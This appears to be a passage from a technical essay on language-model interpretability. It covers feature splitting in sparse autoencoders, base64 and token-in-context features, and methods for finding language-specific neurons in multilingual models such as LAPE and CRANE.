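### Why larger dictionaries split features

The 4,096-feature dictionary has three base64 features, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. The three base64 features in the smaller dictionary have similar directions, as we would expect from their similar effects on predictions. The encoder weights that detect them are less similar, which helps the autoencoder distinguish them.

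The autoencoder's training objective can explain why splitting happens. Suppose letters and digits in base64 produce two patterns of neuron activity at an angle $\theta$ to each other, both of length $a$. A single feature halfway between them leaves a squared error of

$$a^2\sin^2(\theta/2)$$

on every base64 token. At 40 degrees, this is 12% of the pattern's squared length. A second feature removes the error, but a small dictionary can reduce its total error more by using that feature for a context it does not yet cover. In a larger dictionary, fewer such contexts remain, so splitting base64 becomes worthwhile.

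By this argument, a dictionary would split any sufficiently large and common variation in the activations, even a continuous one. The number of base64 features therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a set of "true" features in tight clusters, which small dictionaries summarise and large ones separate. They also consider that some features may be continuous surfaces with no natural division into a finite number of directions, in which case splitting could continue indefinitely.

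The digit feature is some evidence that the model itself makes the distinction, because the feature's low weights for digits match a rule of the tokenizer. But this shows only that the model's computation depends on the difference between letters and digits, which the model could represent without using two separate features.

Feature splitting also occurs in much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. A single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained entirely new features, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest dictionary.

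Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a dedicated feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that are ever active in a large sample). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have that chance. If the same holds for encodings, a dictionary may have many features for base64 and none for a rare encoding that the model also recognises. Information about the rare encoding could still be spread across several broader features.

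### A weak correlation with a simple score

Bricken and colleagues tested the letter feature, A/1/2357, against a score like the one for DNA, but with a probability of 1/64 for each base64 character. The correlation was only 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the Arabic feature, which the researchers attribute mainly to the score being too broad.

Hexadecimal strings, which programmers use for colours and file checksums, represent numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. These characters all belong to base64 too, so hexadecimal strings get a high base64 score, even though the model has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817. A better score would compare the two encodings. A long string is rarely ambiguous, because the chance that 20 random base64 characters are all hexadecimal digits is $(16/64)^{20}$, or about one in a trillion.

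The digit feature also lowers the correlation, because it covers base64 tokens on which the letter feature is inactive. A fairer test would leave out hexadecimal strings and compare the score with the combined activity of all three base64 features. By the approximation used for Hebrew, a correlation of 0.38 would also fit a feature that is active on every base64 token but has 86% of its activations elsewhere. Random examples from across the range of activations make this unlikely, since they show that the letter feature is quite specific to base64.

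Tokens that belong to several contexts are a further complication. "Fr" in lower case is a possible piece of base64 and a common abbreviation for French. Suppose it makes up one in 100,000 tokens in general, while "zF" makes up one in 10 million. Both have a probability of 1/4,096 as a pair of random base64 characters, so their scores are

$$\ln\frac{1/4{,}096}{10^{-5}}\approx 3.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{1/4{,}096}{10^{-7}}\approx 7.8.$$

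From the same numbers, we can calculate how far the model should raise each logit if it starts from general frequencies. "Fr" needs a much smaller boost because the model already gives it a higher probability. This may explain why the feature's logit weights change gradually from ordinary tokens to those typical of base64, whereas Arabic tokens form a clearly separate group.

As with Arabic, no single neuron matches the feature. The most correlated neuron, 470, has a correlation of 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The second model's dictionary has a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.85.

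### The neurons in the SoLU models

A different one-layer model did have a base64 neuron. In 2022, the Anthropic team that found separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans was testing a nonlinearity called SoLU, or softmax linear unit. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

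SoLU favours signals concentrated in one neuron. In a layer of 16 neurons, a signal of 4 in one neuron and 0 in the rest gives an output of about 3.1. A signal of the same length spread evenly, with 1 in each neuron, gives an output of length 0.25. But a normalisation step after SoLU can amplify weak signals again, so models that use SoLU could still spread some features across neurons.

Researchers found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capital letters in a one-layer SoLU model. The base64 neuron raised the logits of random-looking, mixed-case tokens and lowered those of common English words. Bricken and colleagues found features for all three contexts in their smallest dictionary (A/0/45 for base64, A/0/119 for hexadecimal and A/0/317 for capitals), although their model used ReLU instead of SoLU and somewhat different training data. The base64 feature appeared so reliably that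 they used it to check whether a new dictionary had trained properly.

This suggests that different models learn to recognise some of the same contexts even when they represent them differently. The SoLU model had a neuron for base64, while the ReLU model represented it across many neurons. But the researchers noticed these matches while browsing and did not compare the models systematically. The three contexts are also easy to recognise from their characters, and recognising them would help almost any model trained on internet text. The agreement may reflect the text more than how models work, and it is not evidence that the models detect base64 with the same circuit.

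Larger SoLU models appeared to have separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3" in a hexadecimal string, where a smaller model had one for hexadecimal in general. This resembles the split between letters and digits in base64, but that split came from using a larger dictionary, which only describes the same model in more detail. A larger model has more neurons and may compute something new.

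### Features for code in larger models

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet include features for basic elements of code. When Templeton and colleagues marked where several of them were active, the result looked like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. The researchers had chosen these features because they were active on Python. Some were also active on Java, which is fairly similar, but not on more distant languages such as Haskell.

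Other features represent what code does. Feature 1M/1013764 is active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in English prose. It is also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it seems to represent errors in code generally. Holding it at a high value made the model predict an error message for code that had no bug. Holding it at a strongly negative value made the model predict the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

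Feature 1M/697189 is active on the name of a function that adds numbers. It was active on "bar" when the researchers defined that function as addition, but not when they defined it as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. This feature also depends on the definitions in a particular program, whereas a context neuron such as the one for Go only needs to detect the kind of text.

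Research on neurons in other large models has also found that programming languages are hard to separate. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied 11 programming languages and English in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often each neuron was active in each language, rescaled these rates to sum to 1, and calculated their entropy:

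$$H=-\sum_z p_z\ln p_z$$

A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in all 12 has an entropy of $\ln 12\approx 2.5$. Neurons with low entropy were switched off to measure how much worse the model predicted each language.

In Llama 3.1, intervening on the neurons selected for a language usually harmed that language most. The difference was less clear for Java and C#, which the model represents in much the same way as several other languages. In CodeLlama, only English was found to have clearly specific neurons. The model may share its neurons between programming languages because its later training was mostly on code.

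Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied the same entropy method to Llama 3.1 8B and found it unreliable. They had the model write programs and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all tests. Switching off the supposed Python neurons lowered the success rate from 46% to 43% in Python, but from 41% to 26% in JavaScript. Switching off the supposed Java neurons raised the success rate in Java from 49% to 52%. The benchmark has only 164 problems per language, so each rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The changes in Python and Java could easily be noise, but the drop in JavaScript is much less likely to be.

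The two results don't necessarily conflict. Predicting existing code measures small changes at every token, while a written program either passes its tests or fails. The studies also switched off different sets of neurons. Yin and colleagues argue that entropy is a poor guide for code because languages share constructs such as "for" and "while". They propose a score that also measures how much the loss depends on the neuron:

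$$\text{PLS}(n,L)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in D_L}\left[\,|a_n(s)|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $a_n(s)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on code sample $s$ from language $L$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

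Yin and colleagues report that removing these neurons sharply reduced performance in the intended language and had little effect on other languages. In Llama 3.1, the method found 4,656 neurons for Python and only 315 for Go. They attribute the difference to stronger activations on Python, so the counts are a poor guide to how much of the model each language uses. The method also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a neuron helps or harms predictions, and the search included units in the attention layers as well as MLP neurons.

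### Encoded text and the topic of encoding

A feature labelled "base64" might be active throughout encoded strings, or on an English sentence that explains what base64 is. Only the first would be a context feature for base64. Labels in public dictionaries can be misleading on this point, and language models write most of them. One source of such dictionaries is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

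One feature of Gemma 2 9B has two conflicting labels on Neuronpedia. One model described it as "references to base64 encoding and decoding", another as "64-bit integer types". The two labels may have only the number 64 in common. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "contentLoaded" and "parsedMessage", which are typical of program code but support neither label. A feature of the smaller Gemma 2 2B has three labels on Neuronpedia, which mention coding patterns, uncommon symbols and the word "new".

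According to Neuronpedia, a feature in Gemma 2 27B labelled "base64 encoding" promotes "sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded". These words belong in a discussion of base64, while a feature for encoded text should promote fragments such as "zF". A hexadecimal feature in an earlier layer is more convincing, because all three of its Neuronpedia labels describe hexadecimal characters and most of the tokens it promotes are single digits. One of those labels mentions long identifiers, while another feature in the same dictionary has a label for hexadecimal colours and numbers. This could be an example of feature splitting, but establishing that would require more than the labels. Both features would have to be compared with one in a smaller dictionary for the same layer.

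Similar questions apply to the dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models, which Google DeepMind (2025) released as Gemma Scope 2. One feature has the label "base64 and hex strings", so it may cover both encodings. Another has the label "Base64 encoded strings" and lowers the logits of "is", "of" and "was", much as the SoLU neuron did for common English words. But the tokens it promotes include "giugno" (Italian for June) and the French word "effectuées", neither of which is related to base64.

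Logit weights that don't fit a feature's label are only weak evidence against the label, because a feature in the middle of a large model may act mainly through later layers. This may also be true of a feature on Neuronpedia whose label describes long runs of base64 characters, such as those in files that store encryption keys. Its largest logit weights are only about 0.07 and form no recognisable pattern.

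A simple experiment would provide better evidence than the labels. Researchers could give the model base64 strings without mentioning the encoding, and English explanations of base64 without encoded strings. They could add hexadecimal strings and random passwords to check whether the feature responds to unusual characters in general. A feature for encoded text should be active on most tokens of the base64 strings and inactive on the explanations.

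Some features might be active on both base64 text and discussion of base64. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both code with security flaws and abstract discussion of such flaws. A similar feature for base64 would represent the concept of the encoding, and one could not tell from its activity alone whether the input was encoded data or a description of the encoding.

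## How context combines with the current token

The base64 digit feature in the one-layer model is active on single digits, but only inside encoded strings, so it depends on both the current token and the kind of text. Bricken and colleagues call this a token-in-context feature. Some of these features seemed natural to them, since a model should treat "die" differently in German and English, but they were surprised by how many there were. One of the larger dictionaries, A/4, has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text.

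### "The" in mathematics

Even the smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has a feature for "the" in mathematics (A/0/341) and another for the less-than sign in HTML (A/0/20). In the dictionary with 16,384 features, the feature for mathematical "the" has split into separate features for different subjects.

| Feature | Kind of text | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
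| A/2/15021 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

A/0/341 is also active on "this" and "special" in mathematical text. These words have little in common with "the" except that a mathematical noun can follow them, so the feature is better described by its effect on the next token than by the tokens it responds to.

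The small dictionaries also contain features that seem active on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" that begins a word. A model has no obvious reason to use its MLP for this, because it can learn what usually follows "P" without it. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many features for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the logits. The single feature in the small dictionary probably summarized these.

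### One feature per pair, or two features together

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to explain the possible ways to represent a combination. A local code has one unit for each combination, such as "red circle". A compositional code has one unit for "red" and another for "circle", both active on a red circle. With 50,000 tokens and 100 kinds of text, a local code would need 5 million units and a compositional code only 50,100.

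However, the local code is more flexible. A neuron that computes a weighted sum of the local code's units can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. A weighted sum of separate colour and shape units cannot do this, for the same reason that adding a boost for the letter to a boost for the language cannot produce both "gut" and "bot" in German and "got" and "but" in English.

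Token-in-context features are a local code, but the model itself may not use one. It could represent "the" and mathematics separately, and the autoencoder could merge them to reduce its sparsity penalty. If "the" and mathematics add perpendicular vectors of equal length, one feature for the combination reconstructs their sum as well as two separate features do, with a 29% lower penalty, as in the earlier example of Arabic text. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same problem in dictionaries that learn "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

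Merging "the" and mathematics into one feature uses an extra dictionary entry, because the dictionary still needs features for "the" in other texts and for mathematics without "the". Merging is therefore worthwhile mainly for common combinations in large dictionaries, which would explain why A/4 has so many features for "the", the most common English word. But a model that stored pairs would also benefit most from storing common ones, so the number of "the" features does not favour either explanation.

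If one property never occurs without the other, the autoencoder can merge them without an extra dictionary entry. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows in a toy model that the sparsity penalty then makes one feature active where there should be two. This absorption leaves a gap in the broader feature. For example, a feature for female names might be inactive on "Lily" because that name has its own feature. The main Arabic feature seems to have such a gap at the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead. The toy model's autoencoder correctly separated features that occurred independently. "The" and mathematics often occur apart, so absorption is a less convincing explanation for "the" in mathematics than for "al-".

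### Sharper predictions

Bricken and colleagues think the model itself probably stores pairs of token and context to some extent. If it represented "the" and physics independently, its logits would be the sum of a boost for tokens that follow "the" and a boost for tokens common in physics. A feature for the pair could make a sharper prediction.

The benefit depends on how the token and the context interact. Let $t$ be the current token, $c$ the kind of text and $v$ a possible next token. Apart from a constant that is the same for every $v$,

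$$\ln P(v\mid t,c)=\ln P(v)+\ln P(t\mid v)+\ln P(c\mid v)+\ln\frac{P(t,c\mid v)}{P(t\mid v)\,P(c\mid v)}.$$

Only the last term depends on the token and the context together. It is zero if the token and the context are independent given the next token, which is the assumption behind naive Bayes. Adding their separate boosts then makes the prediction as sharp as it should be. If "the" multiplies the odds of nouns by 50 and a physics context multiplies the odds of physics words by 50, the odds of physics nouns rise by a factor of 2,500.

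Adding separate terms for the context and the current token fails when a word is used differently in different fields. Suppose that 10% of all uses of "gauge" are in physics, and that "gauge" follows "the" in 40% of those uses but only 5% of the others. Overall, it follows "the" in 8.5% of its uses. A model that adds the separate terms uses this average, so in physics it gives "gauge" only about a fifth of the weight it should have after "the" ($0.085/0.40$). A feature that activates on "the" in physics text can supply the missing factor of 4.7.

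The lists of promoted tokens don't show whether the model needs such corrections, because a feature for machine learning in general could also promote "dataset", and a feature for "the" could promote nouns. Better evidence would be a token that the pair promotes much more than the two separate boosts would predict. Its logit weight would also have to affect the model's outputs in practice, because some large weights are only interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) offer a way to check this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They break a new one-layer transformer down into weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, and score each weight by its effect on the model's outputs.

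The design of a one-layer model gives another reason to expect pairs. The current token's vector reaches the logits directly through the residual stream, and attention can add a contribution from the surrounding text. The model can therefore sum these separate boosts without its MLP. The MLP is more useful for combining several tokens nonlinearly, so we should expect its dictionary to contain many combinations. But the dictionary also includes feature A/2/12310, which predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", something attention could do alone.

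Some models also have single neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular context. The larger SoLU models have separate neurons for the less-than sign in Python, in chat logs and in HTML, and for "die" in three languages. These neurons are part of the model, so an autoencoder's penalty cannot have created them. However, SoLU favours signals concentrated in one neuron, so it may have made such neurons more common in these models than in others.

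### What would decide the question

A linear probe would not show whether a model has a separate feature for mathematics. As Olah points out, a probe can detect "red" in a local code by adding up the units for every red shape, even though no unit represents red itself. A probe that detects mathematics could likewise be adding up many token-in-context features.

Another approach is to build the separation into the dictionary and see whether it still describes the model well. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, gave the autoencoder a lookup table with one learned vector $r_t$ for each token $t$, so that the reconstruction becomes

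$$\hat x=b_d+r_t+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The table supplies whatever a token contributes in every context, and the features only have to account for the rest. On GPT-2 Small, this gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. The features were also rated more complex in a small blind rating. On a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantic content), the average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type of autoencoder and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another.

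In a public GPT-2 dictionary without such a table, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They attribute this to the training data, in which short token sequences recur far more often than any particular long context. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also cites the training objective, which favours surface-level features because it reconstructs each token's state separately with only a few features.

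These results show that a dictionary can make a model look more dependent on individual tokens than it is, but they are weaker evidence about features such as "the" in mathematical text. Dooms and Wilhelm identified token features by running the model on each token with no preceding text, which would probably leave a token-in-context feature inactive. They also studied the residual stream, which contains the token's own vector as a separate term, while Bricken and colleagues studied MLP activations, where a nonlinearity has already acted on the token and its context together. One could train an autoencoder with a lookup table on MLP activations and count the features for "the" again. If over a hundred remained, a fixed contribution from the token could not explain them.

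A related method, from *Priors in Time* (2025), divides each activation into a part that the preceding context predicts and a part that is new. This separates slowly changing information, which includes most information about the kind of text, from quickly changing information. Because the method assumes this division, its results alone cannot show that the model makes it.

Many features in newer models are also tied to a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features in several models, including Gemma 3. Depending on the model, layer and text, between 30% and 78% of the candidates had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. A feature for every "the" and a feature for "the" in mathematics would both meet this criterion, so it cannot distinguish a token feature from a token-in-context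 feature.

A more direct test would not need a dictionary. Let $x$ be the MLP's activations at the last token of a passage, with $M$ for mathematical text and $N$ for news. Researchers could compute

$$\Delta=x(\text{the},M)-x(\text{the},N)-x(\text{of},M)+x(\text{of},N).$$

If the token and the context contribute separately, their contributions cancel and $\Delta$ is zero. If the model has a direction for "the" in mathematics, $\Delta$ should point partly in that direction. Nonlinear neurons will almost always make $\Delta$ nonzero, so researchers would also have to subtract it from the activations and measure whether the model's predictions get worse.

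*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for the effects of features. The comparison involves removing or keeping sets of features while holding the rest of the activation fixed, then checking whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. This is most informative in deeper models, because in a one-layer model the effects on the logits add up almost by design.

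The model might also combine tokens and contexts by a general rule, without storing either pairs or a simple sum. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, developed a method that could represent such a rule. They had previously used transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with sparse features. For addition, a transcoder learned separate features for individual facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The new method imitates the layer with

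$$f(x)=\sum_k \phi(e_k\cdot x-b_k)\,U_kV_k\,x.$$

The $\phi$ factor determines when a transformation is active, and the matrix $U_kV_k$ then acts on everything in the residual stream. For example, one transformation is active on Spanish text and could change the effect of every Spanish token without a separate feature for each. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest versions outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that a long list of pairs can describe a layer's outputs without capturing how the layer produces them.

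### Characters that take two tokens

Some combinations are easier to interpret because the writing system determines what can come next. UTF-8, the standard way to store Unicode text, uses two to four bytes for every character beyond the basic English set. If a character is too rare to have its own token, the tokenizer splits its bytes across multiple tokens.

The Tamil letter ண consists of the bytes E0, AE and A3. The tokenizer makes one token from the first two bytes and another from the last. The first token narrows the character down to 64 positions in the Tamil part of Unicode, and the second selects one of them. The second token can't identify the letter by itself, because A3 is also the last byte of "£".

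The one-layer model alternates between two features when it processes Tamil. One is active on prefixes and promotes suffixes, while the other is active on suffixes and promotes prefixes. Only the suffix feature needs information from earlier tokens, because the prefix E0 AE occurs only in Tamil and therefore identifies the script. After the suffix A3, predicting another Tamil prefix requires information that the script is Tamil, which attention can supply from the preceding tokens.

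Arabic has a similar division. The main Arabic feature is active only on the last token of a split character, and A/1/3399 is active on the first.

Chinese is more complicated because many common characters have their own tokens, while others are split into prefixes and suffixes. The model again uses two features. One is active on prefixes and promotes suffixes. The other is active on suffixes and whole characters, and promotes prefixes and whole characters. This grouping makes sense because a suffix completes a character, so the same tokens can follow a suffix or a whole character.

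### Loops through generated text

When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. One feature can therefore activate another by making a suitable token more likely. Bricken and colleagues compare such sequences of features to finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states according to the symbols they read. The active feature corresponds to the state.

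| Kind of text | Feature active on | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| base64 | base64 tokens | more base64 tokens |
| Names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE | words in capitals (A/0/207) | underscores |
| Names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE | underscores (A/0/358) | words in capitals |
| Tamil | prefixes | suffixes |
| Tamil | suffixes | prefixes |

The base64 feature forms the simplest loop because the tokens it promotes activate it again. If the next token is base64 with probability $q$ at every step, the model will generate an average of $q/(1-q)$ more base64 tokens before it generates any other kind. This average equals the odds that the next token is base64, so boosting all base64 tokens by $b$ logits multiplies the average by $e^b$. A boost of 2.4 logits would extend the average run from 9 tokens to about 100.

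The smallest dictionary uses four features for HTML. A less-than sign leads to a tag name, which leads to the closing bracket, then to a line break and indentation, and then to another less-than sign. The path can also branch, because a tag may contain an attribute such as "href", which this dictionary does not describe well.

In IRC chat logs, the less-than sign starts a different sequence, a user's nickname followed by a message. The current token is the same in both cases, so the surrounding text has to determine which sequence the model continues.

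Some sequences of features do not loop, such as a chain in larger dictionaries like A/4 that reproduces part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many software licences. Each feature responds to one point in the phrase and promotes the next token, so the model seems to have memorised the phrase.

The comparison with automata has limits. The last state and token do not fully determine the next state, because the model usually picks its next token at random from its predicted probabilities and attention can use tokens from much earlier. The number of states also depends on the dictionary's size, because larger dictionaries split features further.

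Bricken and colleagues stress that these features were not trained to work together, because the model predicted existing text during training and never received its own output as input. The Tamil prefix feature promotes suffixes because suffixes follow prefixes in real text, and the suffix feature is useful for the same reason. If a model were trained by reinforcement learning on text it generates, its features might adapt to one another through the tokens they produce.

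### Combining them in one MLP

The German circuit in Pythia 70M connects its parts through the model's weights and needs MLP layers after L3N669. A one-layer model has no later MLP layers, so its only MLP has to detect the context and combine it with the current token in one step.

Suppose a neuron in the one-layer model outputs $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$, where $x$ is 1 if the current token is "the" and $y$ is the evidence for mathematics that attention has averaged over earlier tokens. On "the", the output equals $y$, which might be 0.3 after a few words and 0.9 later in the passage. In a model with more layers, a context neuron in an earlier layer could suppress weak evidence and then send the result to many later neurons. In the one-layer model, each group of neurons that represents a pair of token and context has to handle weak or misleading evidence itself.

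The one-layer model also could not develop as Pythia did, where completions that already worked came to depend on a context neuron in an earlier layer, because it has no connections between MLP neurons for training to strengthen. In Pythia, researchers could train dictionaries on the last two MLP layers and look for features that respond to the beginnings of German trigrams only in German text. If holding L3N669 at its value for English text turned those features off, they would be token-in-context features that depend on a separate context neuron.

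## Language neurons and features in larger multilingual models

LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million MLP neurons, almost 190 times as many as Pythia 70M. Newer models can write in dozens of languages. Researchers have found neurons in large multilingual models that are active mainly in one language, and switching off sets of them usually harms performance in that language more than in others. These experiments measure loss, test scores and the language of the output, but they don't test whether a language neuron controls the completion of particular n-grams, as L3N669 does in Pythia.

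### Selecting neurons by entropy

Most of these studies use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Kargaran and colleagues later calculated the same entropy for programming languages.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of German tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of three other languages. The rates add to 0.66, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.91 for German and 0.03 for each of the others. The entropy is 0.40, compared with a maximum of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ for a neuron equally active in all four languages.

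The entropy depends only on the ratios between the rates. A neuron that is active on 3% of German tokens and 0.1% of tokens in the other languages also scores 0.40, although it may respond to only a few German words. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a high activation rate in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B, the cutoff was 51.5% of tokens, which fits the definition of a context neuron.

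Tang and colleagues ran the model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000. Only 836 of these were for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for every other language. They suggest that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training text. But LAPE can miss neurons that separate English from other languages. If a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in each of the six other languages and never in English, its entropy is $\ln 6\approx1.79$, close to the maximum of $\ln 7\approx1.95$.

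To test the neurons, the researchers set them to zero while the model answered questions, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Ratings also fell for related languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating for French to 2.57, almost as far as zeroing the French neurons did (2.50). *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough.

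A neuron can also have low entropy for reasons other than language. Wikipedia articles in different languages tend to cover different people and places, so a neuron might respond to the subject matter. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the same entropy measure to texts from six cultures. On average, 56.7% of the neurons they selected for a culture were not also selected for its language. The rest were in both sets, so some supposed language neurons may partly track cultural content.

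Script is another possible cause. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and two Aya Expanse models. In Llama, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons and Hindi 781, and neither set overlapped much with those of languages in the Latin alphabet. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex scripts need more dedicated neurons. But a neuron that merely detects Tibetan characters will have low entropy if no other language in the comparison uses them. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which applies LAPE to both neurons and dictionary features, argues that script matters more than linguistic structure in how models encode languages.

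### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero. The Llama models use SiLU, a nonlinearity that resembles GELU and gives slightly negative values for negative inputs. A neuron with activations near −0.2 on English and near −0.05 on everything else would separate English very well, but LAPE would treat it as inactive in every language.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can find such neurons. It estimates the distribution $q_k(v)$ of a neuron's activation $v$ in each language and measures how much two distributions overlap:

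$$S(k,k')=\int\min\big(q_k(v),\,q_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv.$$

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. Two bell curves of the same width have an overlap of 0.32 if their means are two standard deviations apart, and 0.05 if they are four apart. The method then divides the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible. If every overlap between the groups is below a cutoff, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group.

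The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B in seven languages. They ablated each language's neurons by fixing them at their average activation over the other languages. Quirke and colleagues did much the same when they fixed L3N669 at its English average. Both ablations give later layers false information about the language.

In Llama, the new method selected 2,972 neurons specific to one language, while LAPE selected 4,587. The damage per neuron to the intended language was 4.9 times as large with the new method as with LAPE on Wikipedia, and 5.4 times as large on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. Because FLORES has the same sentences in every language, differences in subject matter cannot easily explain the second result.

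The distribution-aware method has a smaller advantage over a newer version of LAPE that also favors neurons with high activation rates. When both methods selected the same number of neurons in Llama, the distribution-aware method's ratio of damage in the intended language to damage elsewhere was only 1.1 to 1.9 times LAPE's. In SmolLM3, it was 2.6 to 3.5 times LAPE's.

This method favours neurons whose activations differ a lot between languages, and a large change to almost any neuron might damage a model. To rule out the size of the change as the explanation, the researchers shifted randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by 0.013 on average, equally in all languages, compared with about 1.2 for the selected neurons.

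About a third of the selected neurons were also on LAPE's list. On Wikipedia, ablating these shared neurons raised the loss by 0.27 on average, and ablating the rest raised it by 0.30. Ablating both groups together raised it by far more than the sum of the two, as in the earlier example of the direct and indirect routes. The total increase divided by the number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of what a single neuron does.

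Chinese was an exception. Ablating the neurons assigned only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.01, because the method had assigned most Chinese neurons to groups of languages. Ablating 232 neurons assigned to Chinese and Japanese as a group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many characters, so these neurons may partly detect script.

### Relevance to the output

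Activity does not show that a model needs a neuron, as the many German neurons in Pythia with no measurable effect illustrate. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore selected neurons by their contribution to the output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and divides it among the components of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant. This gives every neuron a relevance $R$ for each text sample. They then ranked the neurons by the kurtosis of these values in the target language compared with the others:

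$$\text{kurtosis}(R)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$. Kurtosis is high when most values are close together and a few are extreme. A neuron with a relevance of 1 in 1% of samples and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 in half the samples and 0 in the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A context neuron should matter throughout a language, but this criterion may instead favour neurons that matter a lot in a few samples.

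Masking (setting neurons to zero) serves only to test the selection of neurons. Le and Li masked neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and measured the model's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test in each of three languages.

| Neurons masked | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, selected by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese, selected by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
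| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Masking the Vietnamese neurons reduced Vietnamese accuracy to chance, but it also halved the model's advantage over chance in English. Masking the Chinese neurons harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and masking random neurons harmed Chinese more than masking the Chinese neurons did.

Le and Li summarise such results with a score that combines the damage to the target language with the largest damage to any other. CRANE scored 0.33 for English and 0.47 for Vietnamese, while LAPE scored almost zero for both. But unselective damage also raises the score. A model that performed at chance on all three tests would score 0.53 for English under the formula. CRANE found neurons that matter for these tests, but the evidence that they are specific to one language is weak.

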